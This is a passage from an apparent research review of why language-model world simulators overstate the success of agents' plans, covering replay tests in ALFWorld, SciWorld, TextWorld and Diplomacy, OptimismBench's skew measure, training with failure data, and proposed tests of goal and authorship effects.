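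The web store has the lowest ratio of replay success to real success, only 56% for GPT-4o. This does not show optimism, because the simulation was about right on how often GPT-4o's plans would work. Its success rate was 17.4% in the simulated store and 16.5% in replay. The plans were worse than those it made in the real store, where its success rate was 29.4%. A search in the real store can return any of a very large number of products, and a simulator that has never seen the results has to make them up. When the rollouts started from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose to nearly 100%, so the low ratio seems to come mostly from missing information about the products on sale.

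Consistency also depends on which agent uses the simulator. Weaker agents take actions that GPT-4o rarely took, so the simulator has seen few examples of them. Li and Wang's group tested a remedy in SciWorld, where they trained one simulator on 4,000 GPT-4o runs and another on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. On four agents that contributed to neither training set, the average consistency ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91, which they present as a gain in robustness. The underlying rates suggest a more mixed result:

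| Training runs | Real | WM | W2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 37.2% | 25.9% | 33.3% |
| Four agents | 37.2% | 43.5% | 33.7% |

With more varied training data, success in replay hardly changed. The average ratio rose mainly because GPT-4o-mini, which solves few tasks, went from 6.2% to 10.3% in replay, and the average gives its ratio the same weight as the others. Success inside the simulation rose by almost 18 percentage points, so the simulator went from understating the success rate of these agents' plans by 7 points to overstating it by 10. More varied training data may still be worth having, but here it reversed the error in the simulated success rate instead of removing it.

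### How one false transition can spoil a run

A simulator that relies only on a prompt can be far more optimistic. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, compared such a simulator with their own system, Trace2Env, on 100 ALFWorld tasks and 40 SciWorld tasks. The prompted simulator, which they call Direct Prompting, received a description of the environment, the history and the current action in a single model call.

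| Environment and simulator | Real | WM | W2R | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.032 |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.914 |
| SciWorld, prompted | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.529 |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.706 |

In both environments, the prompted simulator gave the higher success rate in simulation and the lower one in replay. In ALFWorld, at least 94 of its 97 simulated successes were false.

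Long and colleagues traced one of these runs. The agent was holding a box of tissues and tried to place it with the command "put", which ALFWorld doesn't support; the right command is "move". In the real environment, nothing happens and the box stays in the agent's inventory. The prompted simulator described a successful placement, and its later responses were consistent with that. The simulated run reached its goal, but the replayed one didn't. Reading the simulated run for contradictions would not reveal the error, because everything after the one false step follows from it.

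The same mistake could probably explain much of the 3%. Most ALFWorld tasks end with placing an object somewhere, so an agent whose simulator accepted "put" would have no reason to try "move" and would fail almost every task in replay. If so, the collapse shows how much damage a single wrong rule can do, and is weaker evidence of how often the simulator was wrong.

Trace2Env tries to recover the environment's rules from traces, which are records of earlier actions and the responses to them. It works without further training, in four steps:

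1. A language model turns the traces into a "worldbook", which lists the available actions and the state variables, keeps the recorded transitions and adds general rules. Where an action worked in one trace and failed in another, the difference can reveal a precondition.
2. During a simulated run, the program keeps a separate record of the current state and of earlier turns. A fact that is missing from this record counts as unknown, not as false.
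3. For each new action, the simulating model looks up entries in the worldbook. A filter labels each one as supporting evidence, as uncertain, or as useful only for the format of the response. A trace in which someone read report.txt shows what reading a file looks like, but it doesn't show that the file exists in the current run.
4. The model proposes a response and a list of changes to the state. The program checks the changes on a copy of the state against the worldbook's rules and either commits or rejects them.

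In the run with the tissues, Trace2Env predicted that "put" would do nothing and kept the box in the inventory. When the agent later requested its inventory and a list of commands, the responses included the box and the "move" command, and the agent recovered. For the file move, a worldbook could supply the rule that a move fails without write permission, but it could not supply the permissions of a folder that no one had inspected.

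For ALFWorld, Long and colleagues built the worldbook from 40 successful runs (836 turns in total), none of which were on test tasks. The improvement from 3% to 85% in replay is too large to be chance. The SciWorld improvement, from 18 tasks to 24 out of 40, is much less certain. Trace2Env was still optimistic on SciWorld, with 35 successes in simulation against 24 in replay.

These runs compare only the bare prompt with the complete system, so they don't show whether the rules or the persistent state record accounted for most of the difference. The researchers removed parts separately in another test, where a language model scored single predictions about a computer terminal from 0 to 100. The bare prompt scored 55.8 and the full system 64.9. Removing the state record lowered the score by about 1 point, with a standard error of 0.8. But a state record should matter least for single predictions,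 because the real history is already in the prompt.

### Why weak agents look better than they are

If a simulator is too lenient, testing agents inside it will flatter them, and the agents that really fail most often have the most to gain. Huang and colleagues measured this on 200 TextWorld tasks. They used the simulator that Li and Wang's group had trained, and a version of it that they had retrained with a new reward. These are the counts for two small agents and GPT-5:

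| Agent | Simulator | Success in both | Failure in both | Success only in simulation | Success only in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Original | 0 | 115 | 85 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Retrained | 0 | 181 | 19 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Original | 6 | 124 | 69 | 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Retrained | 5 | 159 | 34 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | Original | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Retrained | 199 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

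Qwen3-0.6B solved none of the tasks in reality and 42.5% of them in the original simulator. Qwen3-1.7B solved 3.5% in reality and 37.5% in simulation, so the simulator also ranked the two agents in the wrong order. Among the tasks each agent failed in reality, the false-success rate was 42.5% for the smaller agent and 36% for the larger. Retraining the simulator lowered these rates to 9.5% and 18%.

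Huang and colleagues describe the false positives both as tasks solved only in the simulation and as tasks that fail when replayed. The table's totals match the agents' separate real runs, so its false positives are tasks solved only in the simulation. The difference matters because an agent in a real run gets feedback and can change course, which a replay does not allow.

Longer runs help explain why weak agents benefit so much. A run stops when the task is complete or after 50 steps. Qwen3-0.6B reached the limit in every real run but in only 57.5% of runs in the original simulator, where the rest ended in a false success. The simulator generates the task-completion signal along with the room description, so each extra step is another chance for a false signal. If this happened at 1.1% of steps, an agent that wandered for up to 50 steps would end with a false success 42% of the time, after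 an average run of about 39 steps. The observed average in the simulator was 36.5. A strong agent finishes after about 12 steps, so it is much less likely to encounter such an error. This calculation assumes a constant error rate and shows only that a rare error would be enough to produce these results.

In the web store, the same type of simulator failed in the opposite way. Real shopping runs never reached the step limit, but 82% to 97% of the simulated runs by four small agents did, because the simulator often failed to reproduce the signal that ends a purchase. The same training method can therefore produce a simulator that is optimistic in one environment and gets stuck in another.

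Huang's group retrained the simulator with a reward based on what an agent would do next. A separate, fixed model computes how likely the next action from a real run is after the real response (ℓ_real) and after the simulated one (ℓ_pred), in average log-probability per token. The reward is

R = −|ℓ_pred − ℓ_real|

and is highest when the two match. It penalizes a response that hides what the agent needs, and also one that makes the right action more obvious than it really is. On a test with 100 web pages, removing the product that the agent was about to click lowered this measure, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, to 0.10, while removing irrelevant products lowered it only to 0.76. A measure of shared words had the order backwards, at 0.96 and 0.80.

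Retraining helped much less in replay. With the original simulator, Qwen3-32B solved all the TextWorld tasks in simulation and 49% in replay, although it solved 97% in the real environment. With the retrained simulator, it solved 99.5% in simulation and 52% in replay. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between simulation and replay fell from 35.5 points to 29.5. Retraining clearly reduced false successes for the weakest agents, but the simulator still badly overrated plans made by stronger ones. The researchers trained each version only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

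### Diplomacy with and without the other players' orders

The environments discussed so far change only when the agent acts. In the board game Diplomacy, by contrast, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centers. In each round, called a phase, the players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A rules engine determines the next board exactly from the current board and everyone's orders, so an agent can work out everything from the rules except the other players' choices.

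*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* tests world models under two conditions. In one, the model gets every player's orders and has to predict only their result. In the other, it gets only the agent's orders and has to guess the rest. Two of the world models were Qwen3 models fine-tuned on 20,000 examples from human games. The other two, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol, were prompted without fine-tuning. The agent's orders came from DipNet, a policy that imitates human players and is not a language model. DipNet also controlled the six opponents.

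Each game started from one of 500 boards and lasted 10 phases. The agent succeeded if it ended with at least as many supply centers as it started with. Playing directly in the engine, it succeeded 65.0% of the time. In the simulated games, DipNet chose orders on the board the world model predicted, and the game ended as a failure if that board was unreadable or impossible. In the replay, the agent's orders went to the engine in sequence while the opponents chose new orders on the real board. Orders that were illegal on the real board had no effect. The consistency ratio is again W2R / Real.

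| World model | WM, all orders known | W2R, all orders known | WM, own orders only | W2R, own orders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 55.8% | 50.8% | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 55.6% | 50.6% | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna, prompted | 18.2% | 34.2% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 41.0% | 41.4% | 83.6% | 39.8% |

The fine-tuned models overstated the success of plans by 5 percentage points when they had all the orders, and by 41 to 42 points when they had only the agent's own orders. GPT-6-Sol's error rose from almost zero to 44 points under the same change. With only the agent's own orders, Qwen3-1.7B simulated success for 414 of the 500 plans, but only 206 succeeded in the engine. It therefore wrongly predicted success for at least 208 of the 294 plans that failed, or at least 71%.

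The consistency ratio barely reflects this. It fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for Qwen3-1.7B and rose from 0.53 to 0.58 for GPT-6-Luna, although Luna's simulated successes went from 16 points too low to 23 points too high. Luna's rate with all the orders was low because it often failed to produce a valid board, which the scoring rule counted as a failure.

Because every policy and rule is deterministic, a perfect world model would reproduce the real game exactly in either condition and give 65.0% in all the columns. Even when given all the orders, the fine-tuned models lost 14 points in replay because they sometimes mispredicted the results of those orders. They predicted the whole board correctly for a single phase in 60% to 65% of cases when given all the orders, and in about 20% when given only the agent's own.

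The result doesn't depend much on the agent. With a stronger version of DipNet, trained by reinforcement learning, the real success rate was 67.4%. The rate was 85.2% in simulations by Qwen3-1.7B with only the agent's orders, and 46.4% in replay. The test is still narrow because it uses one game and opponents that always play the same way. Human opponents would be harder to predict, and a policy that negotiates or bluffs might produce different errors.

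More training data probably helps somewhat. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 examples simulated games from 2,000 other boards, again with only the agent's orders. 72.5% of the simulated games counted as successes, compared with 62.9% of games played in the engine. This gap of about 10 points is smaller than the 18 points for the smaller training set, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the boards came from the training games and DipNet played with a little randomness.

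A new playing policy was then trained on successful games from this simulator, some of which must have been false successes. With 1,000 games, this policy succeeded 43.0% of the time, compared with 47.5% for one trained on real games. With 2,000 games, the rates rose to 47.5% and 54.0%, and the policy trained on real games ended with 0.25 more supply centers on average (standard error 0.11). So optimistic simulated games were still useful as training data, although real games were more useful.

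### Choosing among up to ten candidates

A second experiment is closer to how an agent would use lookahead. At each movement phase, DipNet proposed 1, 2, 4 or 10 sets of orders, and the world model predicted the board after each. The program scored each predicted board by counting the agent's supply centers and adding 0.1 for every surviving unit, then played the highest-scoring set in the engine. Because the agent returned to the real board after every choice, errors could not build up over many phases. The program also scored the same candidates with the engine itself, which gives the best result this method could reach.

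When all the orders were known, the agent won more supply centers as the number of candidates grew. With ten candidates, the Qwen3-1.7B model trained on 320,000 examples nearly matched the engine. When the same model had only the agent's own orders, the agent gained almost nothing from the extra candidates.

The researchers also compared the predicted gain of each chosen set with its actual gain one phase later, using up to 32 candidates. In the condition with only the agent's orders, the predicted gain kept growing as the number of candidates rose, but the actual gain did not. The optimizer's curse predicts this pattern when the scores contain little information about which candidate is better. The candidates did differ in value, since the engine and the better-informed model could find good ones among them, but the model in this condition could not tell them apart.

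A separate test shows why it struggled. The test replaced the agent's recorded orders with alternatives and asked each model to predict the next board for both versions. When the change made no difference to the real next board, Qwen3-1.7B still predicted a difference in 51.5% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 59.6%, given only the agent's orders. Given everyone's orders, the rates fell to 33.1% and 29.4%. A program that picks the best predicted board would favor one candidate over another because of these false differences.

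Players can't see each other's orders in advance, so the better-informed condition is useful only as a diagnostic. With enough training data, this model could predict the consequences of orders well enough to choose among them, and most of its shortfall came from hidden information about the opponents.

### Optimism and lost state

Replay results mix optimism, as when a simulator accepts "put", with drift, in which the simulator gradually loses track of the state. Both lower the success rate in replay. Splitting WM − W2R into two parts gives a rough idea of their roles:

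WM − W2R = (WM − Real) + (Real − W2R)

The first part is how much easier the simulated environment was for the agent than the real one. The second is how much worse the agent's plans became because it made them in the simulation.

| Simulator | WM − Real | Real − W2R | WM − W2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted | +4 | 90 | +94 |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | −5 | 8 | +3 |
| SciWorld, prompted | +7.5 | 40 | +47.5 |
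| SciWorld, Trace2Env | +2.5 | 25 | +27.5 |
| Diplomacy, Qwen3-8B, all orders | −9.4 | 14.4 | +5.0 |
| Diplomacy, Qwen3-8B, own orders only | +17.8 | 22.8 | +40.6 |

In Diplomacy, when the simulator was given only the agent's orders, the simulated game was easier than the real one by 18 points. The simulator also lost track of the game state badly. The researchers ran chains of five phases and scored the last predicted board by how well its units matched the real ones, with 100 as a perfect match. Qwen3-8B scored 86.5 when it worked from the real board at every phase, but 55.4 when it built on its own predictions. With every player's orders, the scores were 97.9 and 94.1. By the tenth phase, many of the agent's orders probably no longer fitted the real board, which would make them fail whether or not the simulator was biased towards success.

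However, the split doesn't fully separate the causes. In ALFWorld the prompted simulator looked only 4 points too easy, yet its plans almost never worked. If those failures came mostly from the "put" error, then a false success caused nearly all of them, but they are counted in the second part. The first part could show little because the agent already solved 93% of the tasks in the real environment.

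A simulator that loses track of state can also make an agent fail where it would succeed in the real game. In one TextWorld run that Huang and colleagues examined, the agent needed to put a lettuce on a stove and did so in 8 steps in the real game. In the original simulator, the agent walked out of the kitchen, the simulator lost the connection between the rooms, and the agent went back and forth until it hit the 50-step limit. The scoring rules here and in Diplomacy count a simulation that breaks down as a failure, so a simulator that often breaks down looks less optimistic than it would otherwise.

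A cleaner test would find the first step where the simulated and real responses differ in a way that matters, and record whether the difference made the task look closer to completion. Huang's group did compare runs step by step, but they measured whether the agent took the same action in both. For Qwen3-8B in TextWorld, 31% of actions matched with the original simulator and 35% with the retrained one. For GPT-4o, 80% and 83% matched. These figures measure how often the runs diverged, but not whether the simulated responses were too optimistic.

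Replay also fixes the whole list of actions in advance. That is a fair test of an agent that plans everything before acting, like the one in MCP-Cosmos, but it is too harsh for an agent like WebDreamer, which replans after every real action. Such an agent would have discovered after one step that "put" did nothing, and could then have tried another command.

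## Controlled comparisons that point to causes

Replay tests find plans that succeed only in simulation, but they rarely show why. The prompted ALFWorld simulator that accepted "put" may have been generally biased toward predicting good outcomes, or it may just have lacked one rule. Telling such explanations apart requires an experiment that changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. Researchers have run such experiments on some proposed causes, but mostly not with language-model agents. For the other causes, the only evidence is individual cases.

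### A general tilt towards good outcomes

Language models might overrate good outcomes whatever the subject, and a simulator built on such a model would do the same. Cho and Koshiyama created *OptimismBench*, with its separate questions about success and failure, to look for this. Its main test consists of 60 short scenarios about exams, small businesses, exercise routines, public policy and the like, none of which has a known answer. The model answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The score for a scenario, which they call skew, is

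skew = s⁺ − (100 − s⁻)

where s⁺ is the estimate for the good outcome and s⁻ the estimate for the bad one. In one scenario, a student has attended most classes before an exam but finds some topics unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 gave 72 for passing and 20 for not passing, so the skew is 72 − 80 = −8, which counts as pessimistic. Over all 60 scenarios, its skew averaged +10.0. Of the 16 models in the test, 14 had a positive average, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7.

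Cho and Koshiyama call the 14 models optimistic, but their formula can't support that label. It rearranges to s⁺ + s⁻ − 100, which treats the two estimates identically. A model that gives success 30 and failure 80 has a skew of +10 and counts as optimistic, although it expects failure. A positive skew means only that the two estimates add up to too much. Average estimates for six of the models, from a smaller pilot, show how much this matters:

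| Model | Mean estimate of success | Mean estimate of failure | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Haiku and Gemini Pro count as optimistic and Sonnet as pessimistic, but all three rated failure more likely than success, by similar margins. Cho and Koshiyama concede that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from inflating its estimates of both success and failure. The same seems to be true of GPT-5.4.

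A habit of overrating whichever outcome is named in the question could still make an agent optimistic if its prompts are about success. WebDreamer's scoring prompt, for example, is about whether the imagined changes amount to success, so a model with this habit would give scores that are too high. A prompt about failure would make its scores too low. Changing only the wording of the question, from success to failure, lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate of the chance of success from 54 to 44.5.

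The skew disappeared on 15 control questions that stated the relevant rate, such as a graduate program that admits 25% of applicants. All the models reported the stated figure, so they can keep two complementary probabilities consistent when the prompt supplies one of them. An agent's prompt could similarly include past results, for instance that none of the last 12 moves into archive worked. But copying a stated rate doesn't require estimating one, and agents often face actions with no recorded rate.

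An explicit warning had less effect. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and that it should correct for this, and its mean estimate fell by 3.6 points. They describe this as about a third of the model's skew of 10, but the two numbers aren't on the same scale because skew adds two estimates. If both estimates fell by 3.6 points, the skew would fall by about 7 without making the model any less inclined to expect success.

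The most controlled part of the study compares eleven base models, which have only learned to continue text, with their chat versions. Each chat version has the same architecture and initial training as its base model, plus post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| Model | Skew, base | Skew, chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
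| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the skew in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. This is fairly good evidence that post-training changes how a model's two estimates add up, and that the direction depends on the developer's recipe. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen's post-training gave more weight to truthfulness and Llama's to helpfulness. Lower skew is not always better, since two of the Qwen models ended up further from zero. The sign of the skew also varies within the Qwen family, where the two larger chat models scored +9.6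 and +11.2 in the main test. The Mistral pair provides little evidence because its base model gave a readable answer only 11% of the time. Two of the Llama base models did so about 60% of the time.

The sign of the skew also depends on what the models are asked to rate. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, the skew was positive for all seven when they rated the significance of opportunities and risks, but negative for six when they rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting. Cho and Koshiyama read the negative scores as caution, but under this formula, weak recommendations both for and against acting could equally produce them.

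The test uses only short stories about other people. No model in it chooses an action or predicts a tool response, so the results provide little evidence about how agents judge their own actions.

### Training data with few failures

A simulator trained mostly on successful runs has few examples of failure to learn from. *WorldGuide* (2026), a method for training robot world models, gives this as a reason to include failures in training. A model that learns from them should represent a mistake as it really unfolds instead of reverting to a successful course.

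The best evidence comes from robots. Xu and colleagues took the released model whose false successes they had measured and fine-tuned two copies of it for the same number of steps. They trained one copy on only the official training data, and the other on that data plus altered demonstrations from one suite of tasks, called Goal. They made these by changing the actions in successful demonstrations from some point onwards, for instance by loosening the grip, tilting the wrist or releasing the object early, at several levels of severity. They then ran every altered sequence to learn its real outcome, and trained on both the failures and the sequences that still succeeded.

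| Suite | False-success rate, official data | False-success rate, altered runs added | False-failure rate, official data | False-failure rate, altered runs added | AUROC, official data | AUROC, altered runs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% | 30% | 31% | 38% | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Spatial | 64% | 48% | 36% | 35% | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Object | 54% | 37% | 57% | 59% | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 99% | 99% | 0.48 | 0.49 |

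On the Goal suite, false successes fell by 50 points and false failures rose by 7, so the model became better at telling success from failure. Some of this improvement carried over to two suites for which it had seen no altered runs, but the fourth suite did not improve. The Goal result in the table is the best of four separate trainings, in which the false-success rate ranged from 30% to 43%. The test failures were also of the same types as the training failures.

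The kind of failure also mattered. In another comparison, Xu and colleagues kept the number of failures per task, the successful runs and the training budget equal. The model valued successful sequences an average of 0.124 higher than failing ones when the failures were altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 higher when the robot's own control program had produced them.

Their explanation is that an ordinary run shows only one action from each starting situation, so a model can fit the data by learning which situations end well without learning what the action does. An altered demonstration starts from the same situation as the original but ends differently, so the model has to use the action to predict both outcomes. In the file-move example, a simulator trained on a log where one account always succeeds and another always fails would learn about the accounts. To learn about writing to a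 folder, it would need examples where the same account lists the folder successfully and then fails to move a file into it.

Xu and colleagues repeated the test on a physical robot arm that picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere. They counted a prediction as optimistic if its final image was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. The model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations made optimistic predictions for 27 of 30 failing sequences. Two copies trained with altered demonstrations added did so for 10 and 12 of the 30. The test was small and covered one task, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance.

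Other robot studies mostly agree. The world model in *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) sometimes predicted success when the robot would have failed, if the actions were noisy. Adding noisy training data, 8,000 failed runs of a task in which a robot pushes a block to a goal, narrowed the gap between simulated and real outcomes. A policy trained inside the improved world model succeeded 18.5% of the time on average, up from 17.3%, but this difference was well within the variation between runs.

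*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) is a partial counterexample. Its world model was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations but still generated realistic failures, such as an arm that stops short of its target or drifts away after contact. These are example videos, so they don't show how often the model misses a failure. The model may also have learned about failures from its earlier training data.

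The evidence is much thinner for language-model simulators. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) trained language world models on about 2,100 runs in ScienceWorld, the science lab also known as SciWorld, and about 1,900 in WebArena, a set of test websites. It kept the failed runs because they show how a poor action leads to a bad result, which is a sensible reason but not a measurement of the benefit. Gu and colleagues instead removed failed interactions for Dreamer-7B. Nobody seems to have trained matched versions of such a simulator with different shares of failures.

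Simulators may be more optimistic when their training data contains few failures. Li and Wang's group trained text simulators on GPT-4o's runs. The one for TextWorld, where those runs probably contained almost no failures, overstated the success of plans more than the one for the web store, where GPT-4o usually failed. The environments differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

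### Hidden preconditions and overgeneralization

A simulator with plenty of relevant experience might still apply it too broadly, because an action that usually works can depend on a condition missing from the prompt. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such errors by its system, WorldEvolver. Before each prediction, WorldEvolver searches its record of earlier actions for the five worded most like the proposed one, and adds them and their results to the simulator's prompt.

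In the first case, an ALFWorld agent had to put two soap bottles in a cart and proposed "take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1". The simulator predicted that the agent would pick up the bottle. The real response was "Nothing happens."

The closest match in the record was "take soapbottle 1 from shelf 1", which had worked. The next closest was a visit to the garbage can, where the agent had seen soap bottle 2. Both made a pickup look likely. Similarity here is the number of words two commands share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. The two "take" commands share four of seven words, for a similarity of 0.57. But the second one failed for a reason its wording didn't show. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to an unmet condition without naming it. The agent may still have been carrying the first bottle, since in ALFWorld it can hold only one object at a time. The simulator's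 prompt template has fields for the goal, the current observation, the action, the retrieved examples and some learned rules, but no field for what the agent is holding.

The second case comes from ScienceWorld, where the agent was building a circuit. It proposed "connect green light bulb anode to switch cathode using yellow wire", and the simulator predicted a connection. The environment actually responded, "No known action matches that input." Zhang and colleagues describe this as overgeneralization from similar valid connections, but three of the five retrieved examples were refusals. In those, the agent had named a component without saying which of its contacts to use, and the environment had answered that a connection must specify them. The new command specified both contacts, so it followed the only rule stated in the refusals. It probably failed because of the words "using yellow wire",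 which appear in none of the examples.

These two cases show how the error happens but not how common it is. They also don't establish that the retrieved examples caused it, because there is no prediction for the same action without the examples, and a language model would probably have predicted a pickup anyway. Retrieval clearly helps overall. In ALFWorld, it raised one model's share of predictions that exactly matched the real response from 4% to 47%.

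A direct test would run the same command twice, once with the precondition met and once without, and check whether the prediction changes. Xu and colleagues' altered demonstrations come close for robots, but they vary the action and keep the situation the same. For the file move, the test would need two folders described identically in the prompt except for a line about permissions. If the simulator predicted success for both, it would be failing to apply a rule it had, and missing information would not explain the error.

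### Other people's unknown actions

Many plans depend on what someone else does. For example, asking the owner for write access helps only if the owner agrees, and a simulator that imagines an immediate yes predicts success even when the owner would refuse. The Diplomacy experiments compared fine-tuned simulators with and without the other players' orders, and the simulators overstated the success of plans far more without them. That comparison identifies missing information as a cause, but it doesn't explain why the errors lean towards success.

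Simulations may be optimistic because they describe the most likely course of events, not because the model prefers good outcomes. Suppose ten independent events could each ruin a plan, and each has a 7% chance of happening. Each one probably won't happen, so a simulator that describes the most likely course of events leaves out all ten. The plan then succeeds in every simulation but in only 48% of real attempts. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ran their models at temperature 0, a setting that always selects the most likely next word. Sampling outcomes in proportion to their probabilities would in principle remove this error, if those probabilities were accurate.

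Evidence also suggests that language models portray people as too agreeable. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as stand-ins for real users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. From three months of records on 200 users, the models predicted what each person would do next, such as liking a video, buying a product or writing to customer service. They consistently overestimated how likely users were to act. They also made different users look alike, wrote unrealistically positive and polite messages, and portrayed too few customers as dissatisfied. The researchers attribute the politeness to alignment, the part of post-training that shapes how an assistant behaves.

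A model could overestimate likes and purchases without being optimistic. Most videos presumably get no like from a given viewer, and a model that is bad at judging rare events could overestimate all of them, welcome or not. The shortage of complaints is better evidence that models lean towards pleasant behaviour.

In a follow-up, *OmniSimulator* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the same group tested ways to correct these predictions. They had a larger model reason through each decision in the records of another 200 users, in a fixed order: the person's profile, their recent state, how well the content fits it, whether the choice is deliberate or random, and the final answer. They discarded reasoning that led to the wrong answer and trained small Qwen3 models on the rest. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no behaviours. The F1 score, out of 100, is high only if the model predicts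 most of the actions that happened and few that did not.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Video | Live streams | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 20.3 | 23.0 |
| Correct answers only | 18.5 | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| Free-form reasoning | 23.6 | 27.3 | 27.4 |
| Structured reasoning | 30.2 | 32.4 | 41.0 |

The rate of positive predictions also fell with structured reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that many errors came from an "overly optimistic behavioral prior", meaning that the model predicts engagement unless the user's history counts against it. Training on the same examples with only the correct answers hardly helped, which suggests that more records of what people did may not be enough, at least for a small model and about 10,000 examples. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully separated the effect of the structure from that of discarding bad reasoning. The result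 covers one platform, and nobody has tested whether the same training improves an agent's predictions about, say, a colleague's reply to a request.

### A simulator that has the goal, or that wrote the plan

A simulator that has the agent's goal in its prompt could plausibly write the outcome described in the goal instead of the one the action would cause. No experiment on language-model agents appears to isolate this effect. WebDreamer's simulation prompt has no field for the goal, while WorldEvolver's prompts always state it. One of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with WorldEvolver has instructions that don't mention the goal, but it also retrieves past examples differently, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the goal's effect.

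*Grounding Spatial Relations in a Compact World Model* (2026) reports the closest experiment, on a small world model that is not a language model. In one test, the predictor received a scene and an instruction about where objects were. When the instruction was false, the prediction's agreement score was 1.00 with the instruction and 0.00 with the scene. So a predictor can reproduce its instruction instead of the actual scene, which is the error that critics of goal-aware simulation fear.

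A second test, with about 46,000 recorded steps of a robot pushing blocks, found no such effect. Models with and without the goal were almost equally accurate, and when the goal-aware model was given false goals, its predictions did not follow them. Access to the goal therefore doesn't always corrupt predictions. According to the paper, designers can avoid the risk entirely by withholding the goal from the predictor and using it only to score the predicted outcomes, as WebDreamer does.

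A related risk arises when the simulator has the answer the agent is looking for, as in *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s simulated search engine. If the answer slips into the results for a poor query, the agent succeeds in simulation with a search that would fail in reality. In one example, where the query was unrelated to the answer, the model identified the mismatch in its written reasoning and avoided revealing the answer in the invented results. The example doesn't show how often answers leak, and there is no comparison with a simulator that lacks the answer.

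Testing the effect of the goal would take fairly little compute. The same simulator could predict the result of the same action three times: with the real goal, with no goal, and with a goal the action doesn't serve. For the file move, the unrelated goal might be to find out who can write to archive. If the simulator predicted that the file would reach the folder more often when the goal was to move it there, the goal would be causing false successes, because the real result is the same in all three cases.

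In each of the WebDreamer and WorldEvolver planning tests, a single language model both proposed the actions and predicted their results. Gaps in its knowledge could therefore make it overestimate how well its own plans would work, even if it didn't favour them for being its own. Kaddour and colleagues tested coding agents for self-preference, but those agents judged finished patches, not imagined outcomes.

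*OptimismBench* includes a loosely related test. Cho and Koshiyama reworded their scenarios to be about "you" or a close friend instead of a stranger, and two models' estimates moved by less than two points. This counts against a simple tendency to flatter the person in the story. But the models had not written anyone's plan, so the result is little evidence about whether authorship affects estimates.

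Isolating the effect of authorship would take two models, A and B, that each propose plans for the same tasks and simulate both sets of plans. Replaying every plan would establish the real outcome. The effect of authorship is the average signed error when a model simulates its own plans, minus the average when it simulates the other's. This cancels out any general difference in how optimistic A and B are as simulators, and any difference in how often their plans fail. A further run could name the wrong author in the prompt. If the extra optimism appeared for whichever plans were labelled as the model's own, the model would be favouring its own work. If it appeared for the plans the model actually wrote, whatever the label, the likelier cause would be that the same gap in knowledge produced both the plan and the prediction, and changing the label would not help.

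## Trials of agents with and without lookahead

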